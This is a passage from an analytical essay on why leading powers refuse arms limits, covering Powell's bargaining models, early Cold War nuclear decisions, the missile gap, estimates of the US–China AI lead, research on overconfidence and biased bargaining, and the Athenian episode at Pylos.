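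Many theories of cooperation predict that a long future helps rivals get along, because each has more to lose if the other stops cooperating. But when victory brings a permanent advantage, a longer future also makes that advantage more valuable. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested this in a laboratory experiment and found that conflict became more likely as the future became more important. The result shows that people can respond to this incentive, but it is much weaker evidence about governments, which have to consider casualties, allies and public opinion.

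Powell described another way that concern for the future can make peace harder to reach. A settlement may require both sides to keep paying for weapons to deter each other, while the winner of a conflict could stop. Suppose each side in the earlier example has to spend 15 per period on deterrence. That leaves 70 per period to share, or 700 in total, while conflict would leave 800. No division can then satisfy both sides, even if the balance of power never changes. If they were less patient, with a discount factor of 0.8, a settlement would be worth 350 and conflict 300, so they could make peace.

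An arms limit directly addresses this problem. If it let both sides halve their spending on weapons, a settlement would be worth 850 in total, and peace would again be better than conflict. A leader that complains about the permanent cost of staying ahead therefore has a reason to accept verified limits.

### The American "wasting asset", 1949–1954

The United States lost its nuclear monopoly in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The United States was still far ahead, but its officials expected its lead to shrink. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989), traced how this expectation shaped American strategy over the next five years. He found that thinking about preventive war was surprisingly widespread among officials and officers. They feared, as in Powell's model, that the Soviet Union would become much harder to resist once it had a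 large nuclear force.

Yet the United States did not attack. Its lead was less useful than the size of its stockpile suggested. In May 1949, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. By June 1950, the United States had nearly three hundred atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them, but the Soviet army could still have overrun much of Western Europe. NSC 68, a secret strategy paper of April 1950, considered and rejected a surprise attack on the grounds that bombing alone would probably not make Moscow surrender and that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant.

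Trachtenberg argued that American leaders avoided a showdown early in the Korean War because they thought the country was not ready for one. They rearmed first and became more willing to take risks as their forces grew. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was becoming better able to strike back.

In 1953, President Eisenhower still raised the possibility of starting a war. In a letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, quoted by Powell, he worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might lead to war or to dictatorship at home. In that case, he wrote, the government might have to consider whether to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". Eisenhower seems to have believed that deterrence would work, so Powell reads the letter as an example of deterrence becoming too expensive. By the end of 1954, the administration had formally rejected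 preventive war.

In the numerical example, if conflict costs the leader 300 instead of 100, an 80% chance of winning is worth only 500. The leader would then accept the follower's best credible offer of 640, even though the odds are about to become even. A leader that regards war as too costly gives up little by signing an agreement, so fear of later Soviet demands does not by itself explain why the two governments did not agree to limit nuclear weapons in those years. The United States could also keep building up its forces without going to war or signing a treaty, and it roughly tripled its military spending during the Korean War. Officials who expected this to prolong the American lead had a reason to put off an agreement even if they never intended to fight.

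### Possible remedies

Rivals can make a large concession safer by splitting it into small steps. In a 1996 paper that Powell discusses, Fearon modelled two states bargaining over territory that also affects who would win a later war. Each concession strengthens the side that receives it and leads to further demands, but the states never fight as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power. War becomes possible if one step transfers something decisive, such as a mountain pass. Powell showed that if war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, and the side that wants change is not the one making the offers, the resulting jump in power has to exceed about 11 percentage points to cause a war.

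Gradual exchange also lets each side stop if the other does. But it takes time, so the follower may catch up with the leader before the exchange is complete and then refuse to make its remaining concessions.

A third-party guarantee could protect both sides in the meantime. Powell compares this kind of solution to binding arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. Two great powers have no higher authority to bind them, and few countries are strong enough to act as guarantor by punishing the leading state. Outside guarantees are more plausible for smaller states and for the parties to a civil war.

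An international body can help an agreement hold even if it cannot compel states to comply. In 1951, France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority, partly so that none of them could secretly prepare for war. The Authority could impose fines but could not collect them by force. Chadefaux argues that its monitoring gave early warning of violations, and that the treaty's precise terms meant a government could not pass off a persistent breach as an accident.

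The most promising remedy for a leader is a limit that takes a long time to reverse. On 30 July 1914, the French prime minister ordered troops to withdraw ten kilometres from the German border, but the commander of the army later reversed the order. Limits on warships are harder to reverse because ships take years to build and their crews need long training. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 involved the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

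In the earlier example, a deal was possible when the decline was spread over three periods, but not when it was sudden. A leader can therefore accept a limit that takes three periods to reverse, even if it expects the follower to start rebuilding at once. It may do even better by restarting its own programme during that time. The delay is long for something like a battleship, which takes years to replace once scrapped. It protects the leader less when a capability depends mainly on knowledge, because a country that closes a laboratory can rehire the people who know how to rebuild it.

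## Misjudging how long a lead will last

A leader that postpones an agreement in the hope of better terms is betting that it will still be ahead when it negotiates. Suppose a deal today would give it 80 of a prize worth 100. After a year's wait, it could get 90 if it were still ahead, but only 50 if its rival had caught up. Waiting is better only if the lead has more than a 75% chance of lasting the year. A leader that puts the chance at 90% expects to get 86, so it waits. If the true chance is 50%, waiting yields only 70 on average, and the leader has passed up a better deal because it overestimated the chance that its lead would last.

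Early in the Cold War, many American officials expected the country's atomic monopoly to last far longer than it did. In the late 1950s, many believed that the United States was falling behind in missiles when it was well ahead.

### Why leaders overestimate their leads

A leader that assumes its rival will need as much time as it did tends to overestimate how long its lead will last, because the rival can skip the methods that failed. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that produced the atomic bomb, developed several ways of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work.

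The leader's success also answers the follower's biggest question, whether the technology can be built at all. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work, but in 1949 the hydrogen bomb was still unproven. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, recalled in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that nobody at the time really knew how to make one, or even whether it was possible.

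Secrets can leak without the leading actor finding out until years later. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1944 to 1946 and spied for the Soviet Union. The first Soviet atomic bomb closely followed an American design he passed on. President Truman learned of the espionage on 1 February 1950, five months after that bomb exploded.

American officials disagreed about how much Fuchs had given away. The historians Galison and Bernstein report that Senator Millard Tydings thought Fuchs had saved the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme "perhaps a year or more". J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, doubted that Fuchs had helped it at all. While Fuchs worked there, the Americans had almost no useful information about a hydrogen bomb for him to steal.

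A rival's secrecy hides its progress, and secrecy at home can also keep officials from knowing how far ahead their own country is. In 1949, George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, was helping to decide whether the United States should build a hydrogen bomb. According to Bundy, Kennan never knew how many atomic bombs the country had, or how many it could make before anyone could have a hydrogen bomb.

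### Forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb

Several people who knew the American programme well tried to predict when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. They included General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project; Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who supervised wartime science for the government; and James Franck, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory who led a group of scientists that wanted international control of atomic weapons. After the war, the Central Intelligence Group and its successor, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), took over the forecasting.

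| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | A capable country could match the American position in three or four years |
| May 1945 | Groves | About twenty years |
| June 1945 | Franck's group | Soviet scientists could "retrace our steps within a few years" |
| October 1946 | Central Intelligence Group | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 was the earliest date "remotely possible", and mid-1953 the most probable |
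| 20 September 1949 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, so the CIA's last forecast was already three weeks out of date when the agency issued it. Truman announced the explosion three days after the forecast. American aircraft had collected radioactive debris that proved the test had taken place.

Groves overestimated the length of the American nuclear monopoly by about sixteen years. He thought little of Soviet industry and believed the Soviet Union lacked uranium, and he had tried to buy up much of the world's supply. But Soviet geologists and engineers found enough ore in Central Asia and in the parts of Europe the Red Army had occupied.

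Most of the scientists estimated the length of the lead better than the intelligence agencies did. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* records an estimate that the Soviet Union would need four or five years, and the first Soviet test came just over four years after the first American one. Bush and Conant were slightly too pessimistic. The scientists had little information about the Soviet programme, but they knew that the underlying physics was public and that Soviet physicists were good. This knowledge proved more useful than the agencies' attempts to work out what was happening inside the Soviet Union.

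The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946 even though it overestimated how long its monopoly would last, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Still, a government that expected its monopoly to last until the 1950s or 1960s had less reason to look for a compromise before it ended.

### The decision to build a hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test started a secret argument in Washington over the hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand or more times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. At the end of January 1950, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one. They all nodded, and he said that in that case the United States had no choice.

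Bundy thought this was the right answer to the question Truman had been asked, because the other country would not have stopped if one held back. But nobody had offered the president a mutual ban. Two physicists, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, had suggested something close in October 1949, when they proposed that the United States invite other countries to pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge. According to Bundy, there is no record that anyone asked them to explain further.

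Early designs for the hydrogen bomb did not work. In March 1951, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one that did, and by 1952 the Americans were preparing to test it.

### The disarmament panel of 1952

In April 1952, Secretary of State Dean Acheson appointed five consultants to advise him on disarmament. Oppenheimer chaired the group. The other members were Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA, Dartmouth College president John Dickey, and Joseph Johnson, head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Bundy, then a young professor at Harvard, became the panel's secretary.

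When the consultants met State Department officials on 6 May, they disagreed about which way the balance of power was moving, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). Paul Nitze, the department's director of policy planning, saw two opposing trends, growth in American forces and growth in the Soviet ability to wage atomic war. He did not expect the United States to have an adequate deterrent until after 1954. Oppenheimer said that "time is not necessarily on our side". Bush thought the American ability to deliver atomic bombs to the centre of Soviet power might decline much faster than the Soviet ability to reach the United States.

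Nitze also reported that in September 1950 Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet foreign minister, told delegations from allied countries not to worry about the American arms build-up because the United States could not sustain it for long. Nitze warned that Soviet officials might have had their own reasons for making such statements. But if they believed what they said, they had a reason to wait for the Americans to tire instead of accepting limits while the Soviet Union was behind.

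Johnson asked about a "standstill" agreement, in which both countries would stop adding to their forces. Nitze thought this was nearly impossible in practice, because the two sides would have to agree on what counted as equal in areas such as replacements and training.

Bush then suggested a much narrower agreement, in which the United States would promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. He offered this only as an example of how the Americans could find out whether the Soviet government kept its word without inspecting its territory. Dulles had two other ideas for testing Soviet sincerity. A neutral United Nations commission could inspect a single factory or military installation in each country, or each government could invite the other to watch its next atomic test. The participants agreed that all three proposals deserved careful study.

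### Why a test ban needed no inspectors

Outside monitoring was enough because neither country could be sure that its design worked without testing it, and a test explosion would be too large to hide. It would throw radioactive material into the atmosphere, where the other side could collect it, as the Americans had done in 1949.

A ban would have covered only the step that both sides could see. Scientists in both countries could have continued their calculations and laboratory work, which no outsider could have checked. Bundy compared the ban to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which by 1982 had worked for almost twenty years without inspections.

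The ban would also have been useful only for a short time. Once either side had tested the weapon successfully, it would have known how to make it, and a promise not to test would no longer have kept such bombs out of its arsenal.

### The case for postponing the test

The first American test was due on 1 November 1952, three days before a presidential election in which Truman was not a candidate. Bush urged Acheson in person to delay it. He argued that it was wrong to leave the next president with a more dangerous world he had no part in creating, and that a test would destroy the best chance of a ban.

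Over the summer, the panel worked its reasons into a paper called *The Timing of the Thermonuclear Test*. The consultants expected a successful test to speed up Soviet work, both because Moscow would want to catch up and because the test would prove that such a bomb was possible. Debris from the explosion might also give Soviet scientists clues to the design. (Historians have since disagreed about whether it did, but Soviet equipment was probably not good enough.)

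The panel also doubted that hydrogen bombs would help the United States once both sides had them. The United States and its allies had more large cities and industrial centres for such bombs to destroy. The Soviet Union had less bomb material, and hydrogen bombs would let it do more damage with the same amount.

The consultants argued that the American lead was a reason for restraint, because the United States had so many more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union that it could safely wait to find out whether a ban was possible. Leaders more often treat a large advantage as a reason to keep going.

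### Why the government rejected it

Nitze was the panel's main opponent. He reasoned that if a ban favoured the United States, the Soviet Union would use the time to catch up and then break the ban. He doubted that outside monitoring would always be good enough, and he was sure Moscow would refuse inspectors if they became necessary. He also thought an American hydrogen bomb might frighten the Soviet government into accepting disarmament.

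John Ferguson, Nitze's deputy, had raised a diplomatic objection at the May meeting. The United States had been telling the world that no disarmament plan could work unless countries first disclosed their weapons and let others verify the information. If it now proposed a ban without inspections, many people would conclude that inspections were unnecessary. Other officials also had a public position to protect. The State Department's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952) described the American position on disarmament relative to the Soviet Union as "unusually favorable".

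Nitze's warning about cheating deserves the most weight, because a ban would have allowed Soviet scientists to continue their research, though they could have done that without a ban too. More important, the United States was well prepared to recover if the Soviet Union tested first. Its own device was nearly ready. At about 80 tons, the device was far too heavy to use as a weapon, and American planners expected to need about 18 months after a successful test to produce bombs for the stockpile. During that time, the United States would still have had a much larger arsenal of atomic bombs than the Soviet Union.

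Herbert York, a physicist and former weapons laboratory director, later examined a worse case, in which the Americans did nothing until the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test. After comparing the tests each country carried out, he concluded that the Americans would still have had time to match the Soviet programme. *Weekly Document Bethe Argues Against Mike Test 1952* (2012), a post on a nuclear history blog, takes a similar view of the crash programme that Truman ordered in 1950. Lewis Strauss, an early supporter of the hydrogen bomb, believed that the United States would never have had time to catch up if it had waited for the Soviet test. Bundy found York's technical case persuasive, but he doubted that any president could have survived the political damage if the United States had unilaterally held back and the Soviet Union had then tested first.

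A proposed ban would have been easier to defend than a unilateral halt, since the president could have blamed any failure on Moscow. The panel still had almost no allies. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist, separately wrote to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in September to ask for a postponement, though not because he feared an arms race. In October, Acheson and Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett dismissed the panel's proposal at a National Security Council meeting, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it.

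According to Bundy, nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of a ban. Truman did want to keep the test out of the election campaign, and he let it be known that he would not object if a technical problem delayed it. An official flew to the Pacific to look for a technical reason to delay, but the weather was good. The United States exploded the device on schedule, with a force of about ten million tons of TNT, destroying the island it stood on.

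### Was it a missed opportunity?

In August 1953, only nine months after the American test, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got some of its energy from fusion. In 1954, Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, described the bomb's power as well beyond the range of ordinary fission bombs. But it was only about one twenty-fifth as powerful as the American device and used a different design, which Soviet engineers could not easily scale up. In November 1955, a Soviet aircraft dropped a true hydrogen bomb. The American lead was therefore nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test one counts.

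Barton Bernstein, the historian who wrote with Galison, asked in the title of a later article on the panel whether the United States had missed an opportunity to stop the hydrogen bomb. The strongest evidence that it had is Bundy's observation that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative. The American government rejected a ban without finding out how Stalin would have answered, and for reasons that had little to do with whether the two countries could monitor one.

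The Soviet evidence makes a successful ban seem unlikely. David Holloway found in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet programme followed its own course and that Moscow would probably not have welcomed a proposal to ban tests. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bombs, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken any American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Stalin would have avoided the trap or exploited the mistake, and continued the work either way. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have agreed.

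Truman left office in January 1953, and Stalin died that March. A six-month postponement would have left the decision to new leaders on both sides, who might have been more open to a deal. But by then Soviet scientists were close to testing, so the new leaders in Moscow would have had to stop a programme that was about to succeed.

A ban was unlikely, but the United States would have lost little by asking for one if York was right about how easily it could recover. Nitze may have expected too much from testing first, since the American bomb did not frighten the Soviet Union into disarming.

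After the test, the panel warned in its final report of January 1953 that having more bombs than the Soviet Union would soon matter much less, because the Soviet Union would have enough to devastate the United States. The blogger johnw, in *An Account of the Report of the State Department's Disarmament Panel*, quotes its prediction that a thousand Soviet bombs "might be only a few years away", with five thousand only a few years after that. A country can thus keep its lead in numbers for decades and still lose most of the bargaining power that came with it.

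### The missile gap

A leader can also refuse limits because it wrongly believes it is behind. In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962.

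US intelligence agencies had little evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union was building, so they mostly estimated how many its factories could build. American spy planes found no sign of a large missile force, but they had photographed only part of the country and couldn't rule one out. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy.

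President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed but did not want to reveal the secret U-2 flights. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his winning 1960 presidential campaign. That August, the United States recovered its first photographs from a spy satellite, and over the next year, satellites covered much more of the Soviet Union. In September 1961, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably lower. The United States already had dozens of such missiles, along with others on submarines and a much larger bomber fleet than the Soviet Union.

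If the United States and the Soviet Union had discussed a missile freeze in 1959, American officials who believed in a missile gap would have expected it to lock in Soviet superiority, and they would have refused terms that in fact preserved their own advantage. For Khrushchev, any agreement that let the Americans count his missiles would have exposed his bluff.

Better information did not lead the Kennedy administration to restraint. It knew by late 1961 that the United States was ahead, but it went on to build a force that included a thousand Minuteman missiles. Correcting a bad estimate removes one reason to refuse an agreement, but the leading actor may have others.

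The missile gap also shows that secrecy does not always make a leader complacent. American intelligence agencies had little evidence of a Soviet bomb before 1949 and assumed that it was years away. After Sputnik, they also had little evidence of a large Soviet missile force, but they assumed that one was coming. Both times they relied on what they already believed about the Soviet Union, and Sputnik had changed those beliefs.

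### Measuring the American lead in AI

AI systems are easier to compare than Soviet missiles were to count, because companies in both the United States and China publish many of their models and anyone can test them. The usual method is to measure how long a Chinese model took to match a given score after the best American model first reached it. In January 2026, the research institute Epoch AI used an index combining many tests to estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap had varied between four and fourteen months.

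In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that open models, which anyone can download, were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Many leading Chinese models are open, so the two figures are probably connected, but an American company can also release an open model and a Chinese company can keep one closed. Both estimates are nearly a year old, and companies have since replaced the models being compared.

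These figures measure the lag between released models, which can differ from the lag between each country's best systems. Suppose American companies test their models internally for six months before release, while Chinese companies release theirs at once. A seven-month lag between released models would then mean a real lag of thirteen months. If instead Chinese companies held their models back for six months and American companies released at once, the real lag would be one month. The measured lead can also shrink without anyone catching up, for instance if a leading company starts keeping dangerous models private.

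Test scores can also understate a lead. A company can train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. The trained model may then score nearly as well on familiar tests without matching the stronger one on harder or less familiar work. Distillation also makes the follower dependent on the leader, so its catch-up time, in Gan's sense, can be much longer than the measured lag.

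People usually measure a lead in computing power as a ratio. Suppose one country has eight times as much computing power for AI as its rival. If the leader stopped adding chips and the rival doubled its supply every year, the rival would catch up in three years. If both doubled their supply every year, the rival would never catch up.

A rival with an eighth of the leader's computing power might be only a year or two behind, because better methods steadily reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level. If that requirement halves every eight months, the rival can match the leader's current model in two years, or in one year if it halves every four. The leader's extra computing power may still give it other advantages, such as running many more copies of a model or trying more experiments at once.

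An American official can describe the same lead as months or years, depending on what is measured. When Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were probably many years behind, he was talking about chips. A Chinese official who looks at released models could reasonably believe that his country is less than a year behind. Both estimates are defensible, but the two officials would each expect better terms from a negotiation than the other was willing to give.

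## Overconfidence after success

A leader with good information can still read too much into it. Many historians blame wars on governments that expected to win easily, and a leader that has just done well seems especially likely to expect more success. This explanation assumes that people often overrate their chances, that success makes them do so more, and that the extra confidence leads them to refuse agreements. Psychologists have good evidence for the first assumption. The evidence for the second is thinner, and little of it concerns governments. On the third, experiments show that biased judgment can prevent a settlement, but the bias came from taking a side in a dispute, not from being ahead.

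### How often people overrate themselves

In 1981, the psychologist Ola Svenson reported that 93% of a group of American students considered themselves more skilful drivers than the typical member of the group. In *Overconfidence, Incentives and Digit Ratio* (2016), Neyse, Bosworth and colleagues asked people to predict their scores on a reasoning test. On average, they overestimated their scores.

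In a 2008 review, Don Moore and Paul Healy found that people tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. But when they compare themselves with others, they tend to rank themselves too low on hard tasks and too high on easy ones, because they know less about how hard or easy the others found the task. A government that builds a weapon more easily than it expected might likewise overestimate its lead over a rival.

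A 2023 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that states systematically overestimate their power. The American belief in a missile gap is a clear exception.

Researchers have also looked for a biological cause, with conflicting results. They often use the relative lengths of two fingers as a rough sign of exposure to testosterone before birth. Neyse and colleagues found that men with signs of high exposure were more overconfident when they weren't paid for doing well, but less overconfident when they were. *Self-confidence, Overconfidence and Prenatal Testosterone Exposure* linked overconfidence in men to low exposure. These findings are too inconsistent to explain how governments behave.

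### What success adds

Some extra confidence after a success is reasonable, because a country that wins a battle or builds a weapon first has learned something about its strength. It becomes overconfident only if it raises its expectations more than the evidence justifies.

Success can make people overconfident even when it was pure luck. In a 1975 experiment, Ellen Langer and Jane Roth asked students to predict coin tosses and secretly controlled which guesses were marked as correct. They marked the same number correct for every student, but students whose correct guesses came mostly at the start rated themselves as better at predicting coin tosses than the others did.

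In 2006, Gilles Hilary and Lior Menzly found a similar pattern among professionals. Financial analysts who had predicted company earnings unusually well for several quarters then made forecasts that were less accurate and further from other analysts' forecasts. Their accuracy could have fallen because their earlier success was partly luck, but that would not explain why they moved away from the consensus. They seem to have started trusting their own judgment too much.

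Experience can reduce overconfidence. In *Self-confidence, Overconfidence and Prenatal Testosterone Exposure*, people with more experience of a task were less overconfident about it. Practice usually gives people frequent and clear feedback, but a government that wins a war or is first to build a new weapon gets very little feedback, because such events are rare and each one is different.

Avoiding a disaster can also make people complacent. Weisiger argues that the longer several countries have nuclear weapons without using them, the harder it becomes to create enough concern for serious talks. Decades without a nuclear war are some evidence that one is less likely than people once feared, but little evidence of how bad it would be.

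### Confidence and aggression

In 2006, Dominic Johnson and colleagues published an experiment in which 200 people played the leaders of imaginary countries in a dispute over diamonds. The players competed in pairs and could negotiate, spend money on their armed forces or attack. Before starting, each player predicted how well they would do compared with all the others. The men were overconfident on average and the women were not. The more overconfident players were also more likely to attack.

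The players may simply have been trying to win a game. To get closer to real politics, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012), in *Dead Certain*, asked 130 men at a Californian university to resolve three crises as if they were president of the United States: a hijacked airliner, a Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan and a possible coup in Latin America. In each crisis, the men could make concessions, negotiate or use force, and they rated from 0 to 10 how likely their choice was to succeed. Those who gave higher ratings chose more aggressive policies overall.

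Neither experiment shows that confidence caused the aggression. The researchers did not make some players more confident than others, so a third trait, such as a taste for risk, could explain both the confidence and the aggression. In the later experiment, participants may also have chosen force for other reasons and then persuaded themselves that it would work. That experiment also measured confidence rather than overconfidence, because nobody can know whether an imaginary hostage rescue would have succeeded.

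Overconfidence can even be an advantage. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, simulated a world of competing states and found that the overconfident ones came to predominate. They attacked more often and gained resources when they won, while more cautious states passed up wars they would probably have won. If real competition works the same way, the governments that gain a lead may be unusually overconfident even if success has no effect on their judgment. The simulation would apply poorly, however, to a conflict that could destroy the winner.

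### Self-serving judgments in mock lawsuits

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of experiments that provide the best evidence that biased judgment prevents agreements. Pairs of students read documents from a real case in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each privately predicted what a judge had awarded, and then the pair tried to negotiate a settlement. If they failed, the judge's decision determined what each earned, and both paid legal costs.

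Both students in each pair had the same documents, so neither had private information. Yet those playing the motorcyclist predicted much higher awards than those playing the driver. To find out whether this caused negotiations to fail, the researchers told some students which side they were on before they read the documents and others afterwards. In a later experiment, they asked some students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating.

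| Condition | Average gap between the two sides' predictions | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned their role before reading | About $18,600 | 28% |
| Students learned their role after reading | About $6,900 | 6% |
| Students did not list the weaknesses in their case | About $21,800 | 35% |
| Students listed the weaknesses in their case | About $4,700 | 4% |

The timing of the role assignments mattered because students who already knew their side gave more weight to evidence that favoured it. Merely warning students about the bias did not help. They expected their opponents to be biased but did not think the warning applied to them.

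Bargainers can also disagree about what is fair. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had students negotiate while a strike cost both sides money. Each side thought a fair outcome was one that favoured it, and the larger this bias was, the longer the strikes lasted. A party may therefore refuse a deal it knows is better for it than continued conflict because it considers the terms unfair.

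Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* describes how Babcock and Loewenstein tested whether the same bias affects professionals. They wrote to school board presidents and teachers' union leaders in Pennsylvania and asked both groups to list districts comparable to their own, which negotiators often use to judge what teachers should earn. The unions tended to list higher-paying districts than the boards did. A strike was about 49% more likely in a district where the average salaries on the two lists differed by $1,000 than in one where they were the same.

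These results support the claim that biased judgment causes refusals, but none of the experiments gave one side an early success and then measured whether that side became harder to satisfy. Whether or not it has a lead, a government may be overconfident because its officials spend their time on arguments for their own side.

### When the offer comes from an adversary

People may also reject a good proposal because of who made it. During the Cold War, Constance Stillinger and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. When told it came from President Reagan, 90% said it was balanced or favoured the United States. The figure was 80% when the plan was attributed to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when it was attributed to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation.

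Ifat Maoz and colleagues found a similar effect in 2002 with a peace proposal that the Israeli government had written. Israeli participants rated it lower when the researchers told them it came from the Palestinians.

Some of this suspicion is sensible. Gorbachev would not knowingly have proposed a treaty that harmed his country, so a voter who could not judge the details had reason to wonder what the Soviet Union would gain. But a treaty can benefit both sides, and a government has specialists who can examine the terms. If those specialists still think less of a limit because the rival suggested it, they may reject terms that their own government would have been willing to propose.

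A leader can face this problem just after gaining an advantage, because the follower then often has the most reason to ask for a limit. The leader may take a request for a pause as proof that the rival is in trouble and as a reason to keep going. The experiments did not test this, since neither the pedestrians nor the Israeli participants had just gained an advantage.

### Refused settlements in real lawsuits

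Real lawsuits offer a much larger sample than the mock ones. Kiser and colleagues found that 61% of plaintiffs gained nothing by refusing an offer. Their full study, which appears in the Contra Costa County Bar Association's *A Mediation Skills Workshop*, also covers defendants. Only 24% of defendants would have done as well or better by accepting the plaintiff's demand, but this group lost an average of $1.14 million by refusing. Only about one case in seven gave both sides a better result at trial than the terms they had refused.

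Earlier studies found similar proportions. Samuel Gross and Kent Syverud reported that 61% of plaintiffs in one sample and 65% in another did no better at trial than under the offers they had refused. The figures for defendants were 25% and 26%.

Plaintiffs as a group gained about $424,000 per case, before legal costs, by refusing the defendants' final offers, even though they look badly overconfident at first sight. Averaged over all the cases, the published figures give a final offer of about $112,000, a final demand of about $667,000, and an award of about $536,000. Most plaintiffs lost a little by refusing, while a minority won a great deal.

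Defendants also did better on average than if they had accepted the plaintiffs' final demands, by about $131,000 per case before legal costs. This is possible because the average award fell between the two sides' proposals. Settling at the average award would have given both groups the same result without the cost of a trial. If there was a mistake, it was failing to compromise, and the figures cannot show which side was more responsible. A few enormous awards also strongly affect these averages.

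Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studied an earlier set of cases, explained the pattern by how people treat gains and losses, not by overconfidence. A plaintiff chooses between a certain gain and a gamble on a larger one, while a defendant chooses between a certain loss and a gamble that might avoid it. People are usually more willing to gamble to avoid a loss than to increase a gain. A leader that regards a shrinking lead as a loss might gamble similarly, even if it judges its chances correctly.

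Trueman, a mediator, says that some lawyers do not judge success only by money and would take the same cases to trial again. But when Gross and Syverud interviewed 735 lawyers, only three said that a wish for vindication explained why the case went to trial. Kiser and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to the far larger number of disputes that settle.

### Mutual optimism and its critics

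The historian Geoffrey Blainey centred his theory of war on confidence. In *The Causes of War* (1973), he argued that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength and end when fighting settles the disagreement. This disagreement, known as mutual optimism, makes the two sides' minimum demands add up to more than there is to share.

Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay objected in 2007 that a rational government should not stay optimistic when its rival is also willing to fight. Suppose two countries dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would cost each 10. Each knows whether its own army is strong or weak, and thinks its rival's is equally likely to be either. Equal armies have even odds, while a strong army beats a weak one 90% of the time. If both armies are strong, each country puts its chance of winning at 70%. Fighting then seems worth 60 to each country, more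 than the 50 it would get from an equal split.

But suppose that either country can avoid war by accepting the equal split, and that a weak country would accept it. A strong country should then realise that war will happen only if its rival is strong too. The odds would then be even and fighting would be worth only 40, so the strong country should accept the split too. The rival's willingness to fight is evidence that the rival is stronger than expected. Fey and Ramsay concluded that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational states if either one can choose peace.

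Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in 2011 that the result depends on that last condition. In most crises, no settlement is already available, so one government has to propose terms and the other has to agree to them. An optimistic government may then take the same gamble as the hawk in the earlier example, which offered its rival 3 instead of 23.

Their reply fits arms races better. A follower can stop its own programme but cannot make the leader accept a limit. The race may already be under way by the time the follower's refusal shows that it is stronger than the leader thought. The leader could still make a better offer then, unless it is too committed to its first demand to back down.

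Fey and Ramsay also assume that governments draw the right conclusions from what their rivals do. The students in the mock lawsuits did not, and many failed to settle even though they could see that their opponents were holding out for very different terms. An overconfident government may dismiss its rival's determination as a bluff.

### Athens in 425 BC

In the seventh year of the war between Athens and Sparta, an Athenian fleet sheltered from a storm at Pylos, on the coast of Spartan territory, and the soldiers on board built a fort there. The Spartans tried to recapture Pylos and landed 420 heavily armed soldiers on the nearby island of Sphacteria. The Athenian fleet then won a battle in the harbour and cut off the soldiers on the island.

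Many of the trapped men were full Spartan citizens, whom Sparta could not easily replace. The Athenian historian Thucydides writes in the fourth book of his history that Spartan officials came to look at the situation and at once asked for a truce. The truce let Sparta send a fixed amount of food to the island under Athenian supervision. As security, Sparta handed over about sixty warships, which Athens was to return when the truce ended.

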